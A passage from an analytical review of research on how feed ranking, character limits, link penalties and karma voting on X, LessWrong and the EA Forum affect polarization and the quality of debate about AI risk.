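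Turning ranking off did not move opinions back. A full reversal would have lowered the index by about 0.12 SD, but it rose by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Turning ranking on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarization.

The accounts that people followed may explain the asymmetry. People who switched ranking on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists, and turning ranking off does not remove those accounts. After the switch, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

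Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment respond differently to ranking. They were slightly older and better educated, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for such differences. But the researchers did not measure traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The effect of switching ranking on was also measured in only about 1,200 people, and it seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

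### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of news, entertainment and anger. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position or number of hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). The team considers chronological ranking a rather blunt instrument, according to Stanford University (2025).

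The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser during the summer of 2024. They installed an extension that sent each feed to a language model as it loaded. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. In one group of 727 people, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feed for about half of the participants and kept the others' posts in their original order. In a separate group of 529, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, again with a control group.

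People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group, while people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Average feelings in the United States took about three years to change by that much. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-degree shift is meaningful in polarization research. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

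The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent in one experiment and raised it by only 23 percent in the other, but participants' feelings changed by similar amounts. A modest increase in hostility may therefore affect feelings more than its share of the feed suggests.

In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This goes against the theory that hostility attracts attention. It does not necessarily conflict with Milli's audit, since many angry tweets would not meet the strict definition of hostility that Piccardi and colleagues used.

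*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed reasoning, curiosity or compassion, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. A third added news from credible sources. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and the fifth replaced them with ones likely to interest both sides.

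Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, and promoting thoughtful posts while demoting outrage reduced it by 0.042 SD. Promoting thoughtful posts alone had no significant effect, but the data could not establish that demoting outrage made the difference. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive ranking does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and their knowledge of the news did not improve even when the researchers added news to their feeds.

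### Why the results differ

The experiments agree more than they first seem to, once their designs are side by side:

| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Affective polarization | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking off | No significant change | No significant change |
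| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking on | No significant change | More conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | Fell or rose | Not reported |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Fell slightly | Not reported |

Turning off feed ranking on X, Facebook or Instagram had no detectable effect on users' attitudes. The accounts people already followed may explain this result on X, and perhaps on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues did not test turning ranking on, so their result does not rule out that Facebook's ranking influenced people when they first encountered it.

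Experiments that targeted hostile posts probably changed how people felt about their opponents because they altered exposure to those posts much more than a chronological feed does. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of hostile posts from view, whereas a chronological feed still contains many. A chronological feed can also have effects that cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and either change might affect those feelings.

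The results also depend on what a study measures and when. For many Americans, party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long-held and stable, while views on a recent investigation or a foreign war are easier to change. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, while most of the other studies asked about general attitudes weeks later. In Piccardi's experiment, the warming effect was 3.2 degrees in surveys within the feed but 2.1 degrees after the experiment ended, when the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which even large changes to the ranking did not affect broad measures of well-being. Facebook's researchers concluded that they should ask people about specific experiences instead.

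Some of the null results could also hide small effects. Gauthier and colleagues' figures for switching ranking on imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD for partisanship and affective polarization combined, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found.

Finally, the platforms and periods differ. About half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political. On Facebook in 2020, posts with links to political news made up only 3.9 percent of what American adults saw, a figure that excludes political posts without links. The Facebook experiment took place around a bitter presidential election, when few people were likely to change their minds about the parties. The X experiment took place in a quieter summer, several months after Elon Musk bought the company. No study has varied these factors one at a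 time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Effects on writers

These experiments changed the feeds of only a small number of readers. About 208 million American adults were active on Facebook in 2020, so even if all 23,000 participants had moved to a chronological feed, they would have been about one in 9,000 of those users. A writer with 9,000 typical American followers would have had about one follower in the experiment, and so no reason to write differently. The experiments can therefore test how a feed affects readers, but not whether writers learn to exaggerate or people with moderate views stop posting.

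Readers also influence each other. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that a new ranking changes how people interact rather than affecting each person in isolation. In the Facebook experiment, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. If ranking had made those friends angrier, their anger could have spread to both groups and hidden part of ranking's effect.

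Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because they could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading. Less polarized users also tend to share posts that are less polarizing, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. But writers who lost readers might learn to insult opponents in ways that a language model does not recognise. An experiment on scattered individuals cannot show which response would be more common.

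To test effects on writers, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities that mostly read one another. Researchers can also study changes that a platform makes for everyone, but they then have to rule out other events at the same time as the cause.

### Ranked feeds and the AI risk debate

No published study appears to have randomized people's feeds and then measured their views on AI risk or their feelings about the camps in the debate. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that ranking increases anger, since X uses the same formula for posts about AI and posts about elections. The size of the effect may have changed, because all of the experiments on X took place before the company revised its formula in 2026. The revised formula gave predicted replies much less weight than the 2023 version did.

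The shifts in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found are probably a better guide here than the null results on party loyalty, because fewer people have settled views on AI risk than on the parties. But the experiments don't show which way ranking would move opinions about AI. Republicans disagree about regulating AI, so a shift towards conservative accounts is not necessarily a shift towards accelerationism. Nobody has measured whether X's ranking gives more reach to accelerationists, safety advocates or critics of both.

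Ranked feeds probably influence newcomers most. Someone who became interested in AI last month may pick their first dozen accounts from the ranked feed and keep reading them for years. If X mostly suggests campaigners from one camp, the newcomer will get a one-sided view, and switching later to the chronological feed will do little to correct it. X's tendency to show fewer posts from news outlets would make this worse, since reporters are among the most likely to quote several camps in one article.

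It is harder to tell whether the results on affective polarization apply to debate about AI risk. Piccardi's experiment used a language model to detect hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and that model would probably miss a post that calls safety researchers cultists or accelerationists murderers. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans, whereas many people who see insults about "doomers" are on neither side of the AI debate.

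The experiments provide even less evidence about calibration. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, and Stray and colleagues found none in knowledge of the news, but someone can know many facts and still be overconfident. Researchers could test calibration directly by asking people who had used different feeds to assign probabilities to AI developments over the next few months, then comparing their accuracy. They could also ask participants how warmly they feel towards each camp.

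With a simple comparison of two groups, such an experiment would need about 16/d² people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD). That is about 1,100 per group for an effect of 0.12 SD, similar to the change in opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found, and about 22,000 per group for one of 0.027 SD. Surveying people beforehand reduces these numbers. Researchers could probably recruit 2,200 X users who follow the AI debate, but they are unlikely to find 44,000 without the company's help.

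## Natural experiments on length limits

A rule change that applies to everyone can show whether a site's rules affect how people write, which the feed experiments could not do because they changed what scattered individuals read. On 7 November 2017, Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. Researchers call this a natural experiment because Twitter made the change for its own reasons and it lets them compare behaviour before and after. Few users expected the change and none could choose their limit, so an abrupt shift in how people wrote around that date probably came from the extra space.

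Twitter had noticed that an unusual number of tweets were exactly 140 characters long, a sign that people were shortening them to fit. Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022) recount in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* that the company estimated that 9 percent of English tweets did not fit the old limit and that 274 characters would accommodate 99 percent of them. Twitter kept the old limit for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, in which each character carries more information. Researchers can use tweets in those languages to check for site-wide changes unrelated to the new limit.

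### Civility in replies to politicians

Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019), in *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, analysed 358,242 replies to American politicians from January 2017 to March 2018. They trained a program to label replies as uncivil, justified or constructive, categories they describe in an article for Good Authority. Uncivil replies contained abuse, racist slurs or threats. Justified replies gave information or personal views, usually with a link as evidence, and constructive replies checked facts, resolved conflicts or proposed solutions. They also counted replies that showed empathy and respect for other views, then looked for a break in the daily trends when Twitter's character limit changed.

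After the change, replies were less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, and people were more likely to justify their opinions. The gains were small. The researchers found that the average quality of discussion improved by "over 1 percent", and Philadelphia Magazine's *Penn Study Finds People Who Send Longer Tweets Are Less Mean* reports that people who used the extra space were more civil by about 1.5 percentage points. But only 4 percent of the messages were uncivil to begin with, so if the two figures describe the same measure, 1.5 points is a sizeable share of the original incivility.

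Empathy and respect declined. One reader asked on Bix Dot Blog (2019) how a conversation could become more civil and less respectful at once. The definitions allow this, because someone who replaces an insult with two sentences of rebuttal and a link has become more civil but still hasn't acknowledged the other person's view.

Some of the improvement may simply reflect length, since a longer reply has more room for a link. That can't explain the fall in incivility, because a longer reply also has more room for abuse. A harder problem is that Congress passed a large tax cut in the weeks after the change, which gave people new topics to raise with their representatives. Politics is less likely to cause a sudden break in the trend than a gradual drift, but the study's design can't rule out a political cause.

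Lelkes's explanation is that short messages tend to be abrupt, which comes across as rude. This should apply to debate about AI too. Calling someone a "doomer" takes six characters, while objecting to the person's argument takes at least a sentence. The objection may still be a poor one, and Lelkes acknowledged that the study could not judge the quality of the evidence people cited.

The study measured civility but not calibration, which no other study of the change appears to have measured either. Researchers could at least look for signs of nuance by checking whether words such as "if" and "probably" became more common in tweets about AI after November 2017.

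### What writers cut

Gligorić, Anderson and West (2018), in *How Constraints Affect Content*, compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from just before and just after Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters. The earlier writers had probably shortened their tweets to fit, while the later ones had room to spare. The earlier tweets had more contractions (0.53 per tweet against 0.44), more ampersands (0.16 against 0.11), more abbreviations and fewer uses of "the". Most of these differences did not appear in tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which neither limit affected.

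Such cuts are harmless, because a forecast means the same whether its author writes "I am" or "I'm". The 2022 study, which used a much larger sample of tweets, suggests that writers also cut words that can matter more. Adverbs and conjunctions were among the words most often missing from tweets near the old limit, while writers tended to keep verbs and negations. Many adverbs and conjunctions are dispensable, but cutting "probably" or "if" can change what a forecast means. Gligorić and colleagues report figures only for whole categories, which don't show how often writers cut those two words.

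People still squeezed tweets to fit the new limit, but less often. The researchers estimated the share of tweets affected by fitting a smooth curve to tweet lengths and measuring the excess near the maximum. On the web, the share fell from 18.4 percent at the 140-character limit to 6.9 percent at 280. On phones, it fell from 9.1 to 2.6 percent. Behaviour took about six months to settle. Tweets at the new limit had fewer conjunctions and numbers than slightly shorter ones, and having fewer numbers would be a loss in a debate about probabilities.

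A year after Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters, only 12 percent of tweets were longer than 140, according to company figures in 9to5Mac's *280 character limit has made Twitter users more polite* (2018). But tweets about work, money and death had been among the most likely to reach the old limit, and AI risk involves all three subjects.

### Do shorter posts do better?

The 2018 study found a slight advantage for tweets that people had squeezed to fit the limit. Among tweets by the same users, 21.6 percent of squeezed tweets got at least one retweet, compared with 20.4 percent of unsqueezed tweets of the same length, a relative difference of 6 percent. Tweets well below either limit also did 2 percent better before the change, so part of the difference probably reflects when the tweets were posted. When the researchers matched tweets by hashtag rather than by user, the squeezed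 ones did 3.9 percent worse. Likes hardly differed in either comparison. Together, these results are weak evidence that a tight limit makes tweets more popular.

Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019), in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, ran an experiment to compare versions of the same message. They paid online workers to shorten each of 60 tweets, all exactly 250 characters long, to eight lengths, from about 85 percent of the original down to about 15 percent. Other workers answered three questions about each short version to check that its main meaning had survived, except at the shortest length, where this was essentially impossible. Another group saw each version beside the original and guessed which would get more retweets, casting 27,000 votes in all.

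Tweets tidied by removing one to five characters beat the originals in 65 percent of cases, so the researchers used the tidied versions as their baseline. Cuts of 10 to 20 percent did best, and shortened tweets still beat the baseline up to cuts of 30 to 40 percent, or about 165 characters. Daily social media users liked concise tweets the most, and daily book readers liked them the least.

The voters were predicting which version would be more popular, not which was more accurate. In a pilot, people who preferred the originals often called them more informative or complete. The checks on meaning also missed some changes. A worker cut one tweet about recovering from addiction to about a third of its length, and the short version won 54 percent of votes although it no longer mentioned that addiction is hard.

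The workers' cuts suggest that length limits could distort debates about danger. They kept 64 percent of words for negative emotions and 54 percent of words for positive ones. They kept words about thinking, such as "think" and "maybe", less often than emotional words. All 11 versions that dropped the word "few" did better than a typical version of that length. Dropping it is harmless in "the last few years", but it turns "a few experts expect a catastrophe" into a claim about experts in general. The researchers did not randomize which words people cut, so these patterns are only suggestive.

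### Cutting padding and cutting conditions

Shortening a text can make a claim easier to read by removing padding, but it can also change the claim by removing conditions. The 2019 experiment mostly tested the removal of padding, because the researchers discarded versions that failed the questions about meaning. It therefore cannot establish whether readers reward people for leaving out conditions.

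An invented forecast illustrates the difference:

> If AI systems do most AI research by 2030 and no government requires independent safety tests, I think there is about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills over a billion people by 2040. I could defend anything from 3 to 25 percent. If governments did require tests, I would say 2 percent. The best evidence against me is that no AI system has yet caused deaths on anything like that scale.

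This is 404 characters long. Writing "%" for "percent" and "I'd" for "I would" saves 25 characters without changing the meaning. To get below 280, the writer still has to cut a sentence, and the easiest to cut is the last, which gives the evidence against the forecast. The remaining 278 characters include both conditions, the range and the lower figure.

Cutting the forecast to 140 characters does more damage:

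> If AI systems do most AI research by 2030, I think there's a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills over a billion people by 2040.

The post now omits the condition about safety tests, the range, and the 2 percent figure, so it gives a higher forecast than the writer believes. Suppose the writer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that governments will require tests. The chance of catastrophe, if AI does most AI research, is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, but the post puts it at 10 percent. Someone who scored many such posts would conclude that the writer exaggerates risks, even if the full forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

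The limit does not make this inevitable. A determined writer could fit nearly everything into 132 characters:

> If AI does most AI research by 2030, it has a 10% (3–25%) chance of killing 1bn+ people by 2040 without required safety tests, 2% with them.

This version keeps both conditions, the range and the lower figure, but the prose is clipped. Under a tight limit, writers have to give up either style or conditions, and those who want attention will probably drop the conditions.

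### Threads and long posts

Writers can get around the limit by splitting an argument into a thread, as Jacob Coxon did when resigning over AI safety. Little is known about how this affects nuance. The 2018 study excluded threads because people writing them do not usually trim each post to fit. A *Pacific Standard* comment reprinted in Dayton Daily News' *In Other News* argues that people who don't read a thread from the start see short messages that may seem terse and unfriendly. This is plausible, but the comment includes no measurements. If the invented forecast were a thread with the 10 percent figure in the first post and the conditions in the second, anyone who saw only the first would misunderstand the forecast.

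X now also lets paying subscribers publish full articles on the site. Explained Without Fluff, a marketing newsletter, claims that these will get the widest distribution but offers no evidence. Better evidence on longer limits comes from China, where Wang and Greenwood, in *Too Long, Didn't Read?*, studied a leading microblog that extended its limit in phases. Posts received more likes after the extension, but only people who were already active posted more often. Wang and Greenwood take the likes as a sign of better content, which is doubtful, since people also like posts that flatter their own side. They warn that longer limits may make the silent majority less visible. On X, extra room for nuance could likewise lead to more posts from the people who already dominate the debate about AI.

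The Chinese result is compatible with the slight advantage of squeezed tweets, because Gligorić and colleagues compared tweets of equal length and also found that longer tweets generally got more engagement. Writers may do best when they have plenty of room and edit carefully.

### Links to longer pieces

A writer can also keep the post short and link to a paper or essay that contains the conditions. This helps only if people see the post and open the link.

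Posts with links have had much less reach. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) examined view counts for over 40 million posts, adjusted for each author's popularity. Posts with links had about an eighth of the typical visibility of posts without them in discussion of the war in Ukraine from late 2022 and early 2023, and about a quarter in discussion of the 2024 American election. The pattern did not depend on the linked source's political stance or reliability. The researchers had no access to the ranking system, so they could not prove that the system caused the gap.

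Elon Musk and X's product head, Nikita Bier, said in July 2026 that X had stopped penalising links more than a year earlier (Kanchwala, 2026, *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed*). Links can lose reach without a penalty, however. *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (Roboin, 2025) reports Bier's explanation that people who open a link forget to like or reply to the post, so the system has no signal of whether it was good. PPC Land likewise found no explicit rule against links in the code that X released in January 2026, but concluded that the model learns to rank them lower from engagement data. Either way, a careful writer gets less credit for a post that sends people to an essay than for one that keeps them arguing on X.

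A Nieman Lab analysis from April 2026 is consistent with this. It covered the latest 200 posts from each of 18 large accounts. Accounts that relied heavily on links tended to get much less engagement, MediaCat's *Why Catturd beats the New York Times on X* reports. Nieman Lab cautioned in *Do links hurt news publishers on Twitter?* that links were not the only reason. The analysis measured engagement by likes, replies and reposts, so it did not count people who opened and read an article without doing any of these.

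Many writers put the link in a reply to their own post to avoid the supposed penalty, so readers have to take an extra step to get from the claim to its conditions. A study covered by Fortune (2016) found that about six in ten links shared on Twitter were never clicked. That figure is a decade old and counts links, not readers, so it is weak evidence of how many people open a popular link. Bier said in April 2026 that clicks on links were higher than ever, according to Roboin's *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026), but a record total does not measure what share of the people who see a claim about AI go on to read the argument behind it.

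## Votes and karma on forums

LessWrong and the EA Forum let people write at length, so a writer can include every condition of a forecast. Votes largely determine how many people read the post. They can promote good reasoning if readers judge each contribution for themselves, but they are less useful when readers copy earlier voters (known as herding) or upvote whatever they already believe.

### The effect of a first vote

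Herding is hard to detect by watching a site, because a comment with many upvotes may just be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), got around this by randomly assigning 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit to start with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither. The next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would have upvoted the comment anyway, 66 would do so after the extra upvote. Comments given the extra upvote ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average.

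An extra downvote led some people to downvote the comment too, but led others to upvote it as a correction. The two reactions cancelled out, so final ratings hardly changed.

The extra upvote might have worked by attracting people who upvote a lot, without changing anyone's judgement. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), by one of the researchers, reports little evidence of this. Both kinds of vote drew attention to a comment, but people also became more likely to choose an upvote, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

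Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Their program randomly upvoted new posts, downvoted them or left them alone, and recorded their scores four days later. Among 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11 percent on average and made a post 24.6 percent more likely to reach 2,000 points. A downvote lowered the final score by 5 percent. Reddit moves posts with higher scores up the page, so the upvote may have worked mainly by bringing in more readers. This can't explain the result of the earlier experiment, because that site listed comments by time.

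For comments on Reddit, an extra upvote made no significant difference to the average score, while an extra downvote cut it by 37 percent. The 37 percent figure is doubtful. Each comment was equally likely to get an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither, yet 35,704 got an upvote and only 28,952 got neither. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the researchers probably lost more comments from some groups than from others. The groups of posts were nearly equal in size, as expected.

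LessWrong and the EA Forum display scores and also use them to order posts, so a lucky early upvote could both sway later voters and make the post more visible. Voters may not notice that earlier votes influence them. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

Herding may depend on the subject, however. In the first experiment, it occurred in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics or IT. An argument about AI risk can resemble either group, depending on whether people are discussing a law or a training method.

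### What likes teach writers

Votes may also change what people write next. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this with 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted.

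The effect is small, though it could add up over months. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer and among those in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already normal. The likes may not explain all of it. The researchers adjusted for each user's recent outrage and for events that affected everyone on a given day, but a dispute within a user's own circle could still have raised both the likes on Monday and the outrage on Tuesday.

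Two experiments with 120 participants each provide better evidence of causation. In the first, participants scrolled through a feed and then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged or a neutral political tweet. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the experiment went on. The researchers had given them an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can learn which posts earn likes, but not how much they care about likes.

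In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to prefer those. So people can learn restraint from votes as well as outrage. On a forum where readers upvote stated probabilities and admissions of doubt, newcomers will probably learn to include them. They may also learn to write in the forum's jargon and leave out opinions that its members dislike.

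### A small experiment on LessWrong

In *LW anchoring experiment*, the researcher and blogger Gwern tested whether the first comment under a LessWrong post affects the post's karma. Another user had noticed that many top posts had a first comment beginning "Upvoted". That could mean the comments influenced voters, or just that good posts attract praise.

From February 2012, Gwern and some volunteers flipped a coin each time they published a post. They then used a second account to add a comment that began with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" and a stock reason, such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". They cast no vote with the comment. Gwern recorded each post's karma about a month later.

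The experiment ended early, with only 17 posts. The eight with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. One very popular post accounted for much of the gap, and without it the positive group averaged 33. By a standard test, if the comments had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance in about one experiment in nine (p = 0.11), or one in five with the popular post excluded (p = 0.20).

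Gwern estimated the effect at roughly 0.7 SD, which would be large if it were real. By the rule of thumb used earlier for feed experiments, detecting an effect of that size would take about 33 posts per group. Gwern also tried a different statistical model. That model gave a far stronger result, but it assumes karma varies much less between posts than it actually does.

The experiment's clearest result was that the planted negative comments ended with an average of about −6 karma and the planted positive ones with about 0, although both gave equally weak reasons. Gwern concludes that LessWrong users are hostile to badly argued criticism but tolerate empty praise. If this is still true, a careless critic of the forum's views on AI will lose more karma than an equally careless supporter.

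### How votes count today

LessWrong has changed its voting since then. In 2018, it began to let people choose between a normal vote and a strong one, which they cast by holding the button down. The weight of each depends on the voter's own karma. These were the weights in 2025, according to a guide by jimrandomh and others, and the EA Forum listed the same ones:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
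|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Few people have the heaviest votes. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* lists the EA Forum's leading users at the time. Four had more than 10,000 karma and none had 25,000, so the strongest vote on that forum was worth 9 points.

A few such users can still outvote many newer ones. Suppose that 20 people with 100 karma each like a post and three people with 10,000 karma each dislike it. Leaving aside the author's own vote, the score depends on how strongly each group votes:

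| Votes by the three veterans | Votes by the 20 newer users | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (3 × −2 = −6) | Normal (20 × 1 = 20) | 14 |
| Strong (3 × −9 = −27) | Normal (20 × 1 = 20) | −7 |
| Strong (3 × −9 = −27) | Strong (20 × 3 = 60) | 33 |

In the second case, 87 percent of voters approved of the post, but its score was negative. The newer users could have prevented this by voting strongly, but they couldn't tell they were in the majority because the site shows a total, not individual votes. Much of the veterans' power comes from their willingness to use strong votes. A newer user who votes strongly on everything has more influence on scores than a veteran who never votes strongly.

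The main list of posts on each site ranks them by a score that is based on karma and falls with age, so a new post can rank above an older one that has more karma. If the software divided karma by age in hours, a post with 20 karma after two hours would rank level with one that had 100 after ten hours. The actual formulas differ, but they also make early votes important. A strong downvote worth 9 points removes three-quarters of the karma of a new post that has 12, but less than a tenth of the karma of one that already has 100.

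### What low karma restricts

Karma also limits how often people can write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a post by the site's team, lists the rules as of January 2025. Anyone with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. At −1 or below, the limit was one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Harsher limits applied to people with negative karma if several users had downvoted their recent contributions. The harshest allowed one comment a week, or one post every four weeks. The EA Forum later adopted the same system.

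Under these rules, a single veteran could restrict how often a newcomer comments. A newcomer with 5 karma faces no limit, but if a veteran strongly downvotes one of their comments with a weight of 9, they drop to −4 karma and can write only one comment a day. A moderator said in the comments on the post that one downvote could not restrict anyone, but the published rule for negative karma sets no minimum number of voters.

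The harsher limits require several downvoters, so that one angry person can't impose them. A team member conceded that this works badly, because people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their comments. One strong downvote can then be enough to trigger a limit. A user who had been restricted advised others to write comments that nobody would vote on, which would push the unpopular ones out of the 20 most recent contributions that the software checks. This would lift the restriction, but it would also add useless comments to the site.

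In *What's with all the bans recently*, a LessWrong user objected that nearly all the restricted users were sincerely trying to contribute. A moderator replied that sincere effort alone does not make LessWrong a good place for someone. The team wants to keep standards high as AI draws more people to the site, and it has "particularly high standards for new users showing up to talk about AI". It advises newcomers whose comments on AI lose karma to ask questions in a beginners' thread.

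These limits matter less to people with thousands of karma, who can lose 50 points on an unpopular comment about AI and keep commenting as before. The same comment could leave a newcomer almost unable to reply to critics.

### Arguments over weighted votes

Supporters of weighted votes say that karma is an imperfect but useful sign of judgement. Somebody with 10,000 karma has written many things that other members found valuable, and probably recognises a poor argument or one the forum has already discussed at length. Weighting also protects the site from manipulation. A troll with 20 new accounts can cast votes worth 20 points, which three veterans can cancel. If all votes counted equally, cancelling them would take 20 honest users.

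Some EA Forum users say the system also makes moderation manageable, because voters hide bad comments before a moderator has to read them. Others doubt that the site needs this, since it gets only about 10 posts and 30 comments on a typical day.

Critics mainly worry about groupthink. People who write what the group likes gain karma, which gives their votes more weight, and they can use those votes to reward others who agree with them. For example, a forum might have 60 users who worry about existential risk, each with 1,000 karma and a strong vote worth 6 points, and 40 sceptics, each with 100 karma and a strong vote worth 3. If everyone votes strongly for their own side, the majority has 360 points and the sceptics have 120, so 60 percent of the users control 75 percent of the voting power.

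Vote weights limit this process because the power of a strong vote grows much more slowly than karma. A user with 10,000 karma has only three times the voting power of a user with 100. The groupthink argument also depends on people voting for their own side regardless of a post's quality, but several EA Forum users report that well-argued dissent still gets plenty of upvotes.

Members' satisfaction with the karma system is weak evidence for or against it. One critic on the EA Forum said that older posts lost karma after a controversial argument, and that people put off by the system tend to leave. If they do, the remaining members include fewer of its critics. Karma also depends on how much someone writes, not only on the quality of their judgement, since 500 comments that earn 2 points each bring as much karma as 10 posts that earn 100 each.

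The EA Forum's page on Reddit gives every vote the same weight, and one user finds the discussion there poorer. But committed members mostly write on the main forum, so the difference may come from who takes part. A better test would keep the users the same and change the weights. The software could recalculate the scores of old posts with one point per vote. This would show which posts would have ranked higher, but not how people would have voted if all votes had counted equally.

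### Does karma match later judgement?

If herding seriously distorted karma, high-scoring posts should often disappoint people later. LessWrong's Annual Review offers a way to check this. Each winter, according to LessWrong, members nominate posts that are one to two years old, write critiques and then vote on which proved most valuable. In the final vote, each extra point a member gives the same post uses up more of a fixed allowance, so members have to decide which posts they care about most.

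After the first review, which covered posts from 2018, one reader compared the review votes with the posts' original karma and found a correlation of 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that people had heavily downvoted because of who wrote it. Karma therefore accounted for about 13 to 18 percent of the variation in review votes. The relationship seemed fairly steady up to about 150 karma and unclear above that. Another reader suggested that the most popular posts had gained votes simply because they already had many.

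This is weak evidence of herding, partly because the sample was small. With about 75 posts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.54, and only a few posts had more than 150 karma. The sample also included only posts that members had nominated, which excluded most unpopular ones, and a correlation usually shrinks when the range of scores is narrower. LessWrong introduced strong votes in June 2018, so a score of 150 meant something different in March than in October.

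Karma and review votes also measure different things. People may upvote a post about a new AI model because it is useful that week, and rightly ignore it a year later. A low correlation between karma and review votes would then not show that voters had made a mistake.

A high correlation would not prove that the original votes were sound, either. More people read posts with high karma, so more people can nominate them, and reviewers can see the original scores. If reviewers copy those scores, this herding will raise the correlation. To measure herding, the site would have to hide the karma of randomly chosen posts from some voters and compare their votes with those of voters who can see it, much as Muchnik and colleagues changed the ratings of randomly chosen comments.

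LessWrong has held a review for every year since, and it published the results for 2024 posts in February 2026. Anyone can therefore repeat the calculation with later, larger samples from years when strong votes were available throughout.

The EA Forum held a similar exercise, the Decade Review, in which users scored older posts on a scale from −9 to 9. *Karma Police*, a post on that forum, compares the top 150 posts in the review with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47. But more than half of those 150 posts were missing from the karma list, and the analysis gave them all a rank of 1,000. The correlation therefore mainly reflects whether a post made the karma list, and a different choice of rank could have changed it.

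Another EA Forum user compared karma with one person's estimates of how much good posts had done. The estimates covered only eight posts, all winners of a forum prize. The correlation was about 0.4, with a p-value of 0.3, so there may be no relationship. Even if there is one, karma can't reflect the size of the differences between posts, because a reader can cast a normal vote or a strong one but can't indicate that one post is a thousand times more valuable than another.

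These comparisons suggest that karma is better than chance at picking out posts that members later value. But the people who voted on the posts and those who later judged them largely belong to the same community. If most of them are overconfident about when AGI will arrive, they may upvote an overconfident forecast now and praise it again a year later.

### Posts that everyone can judge

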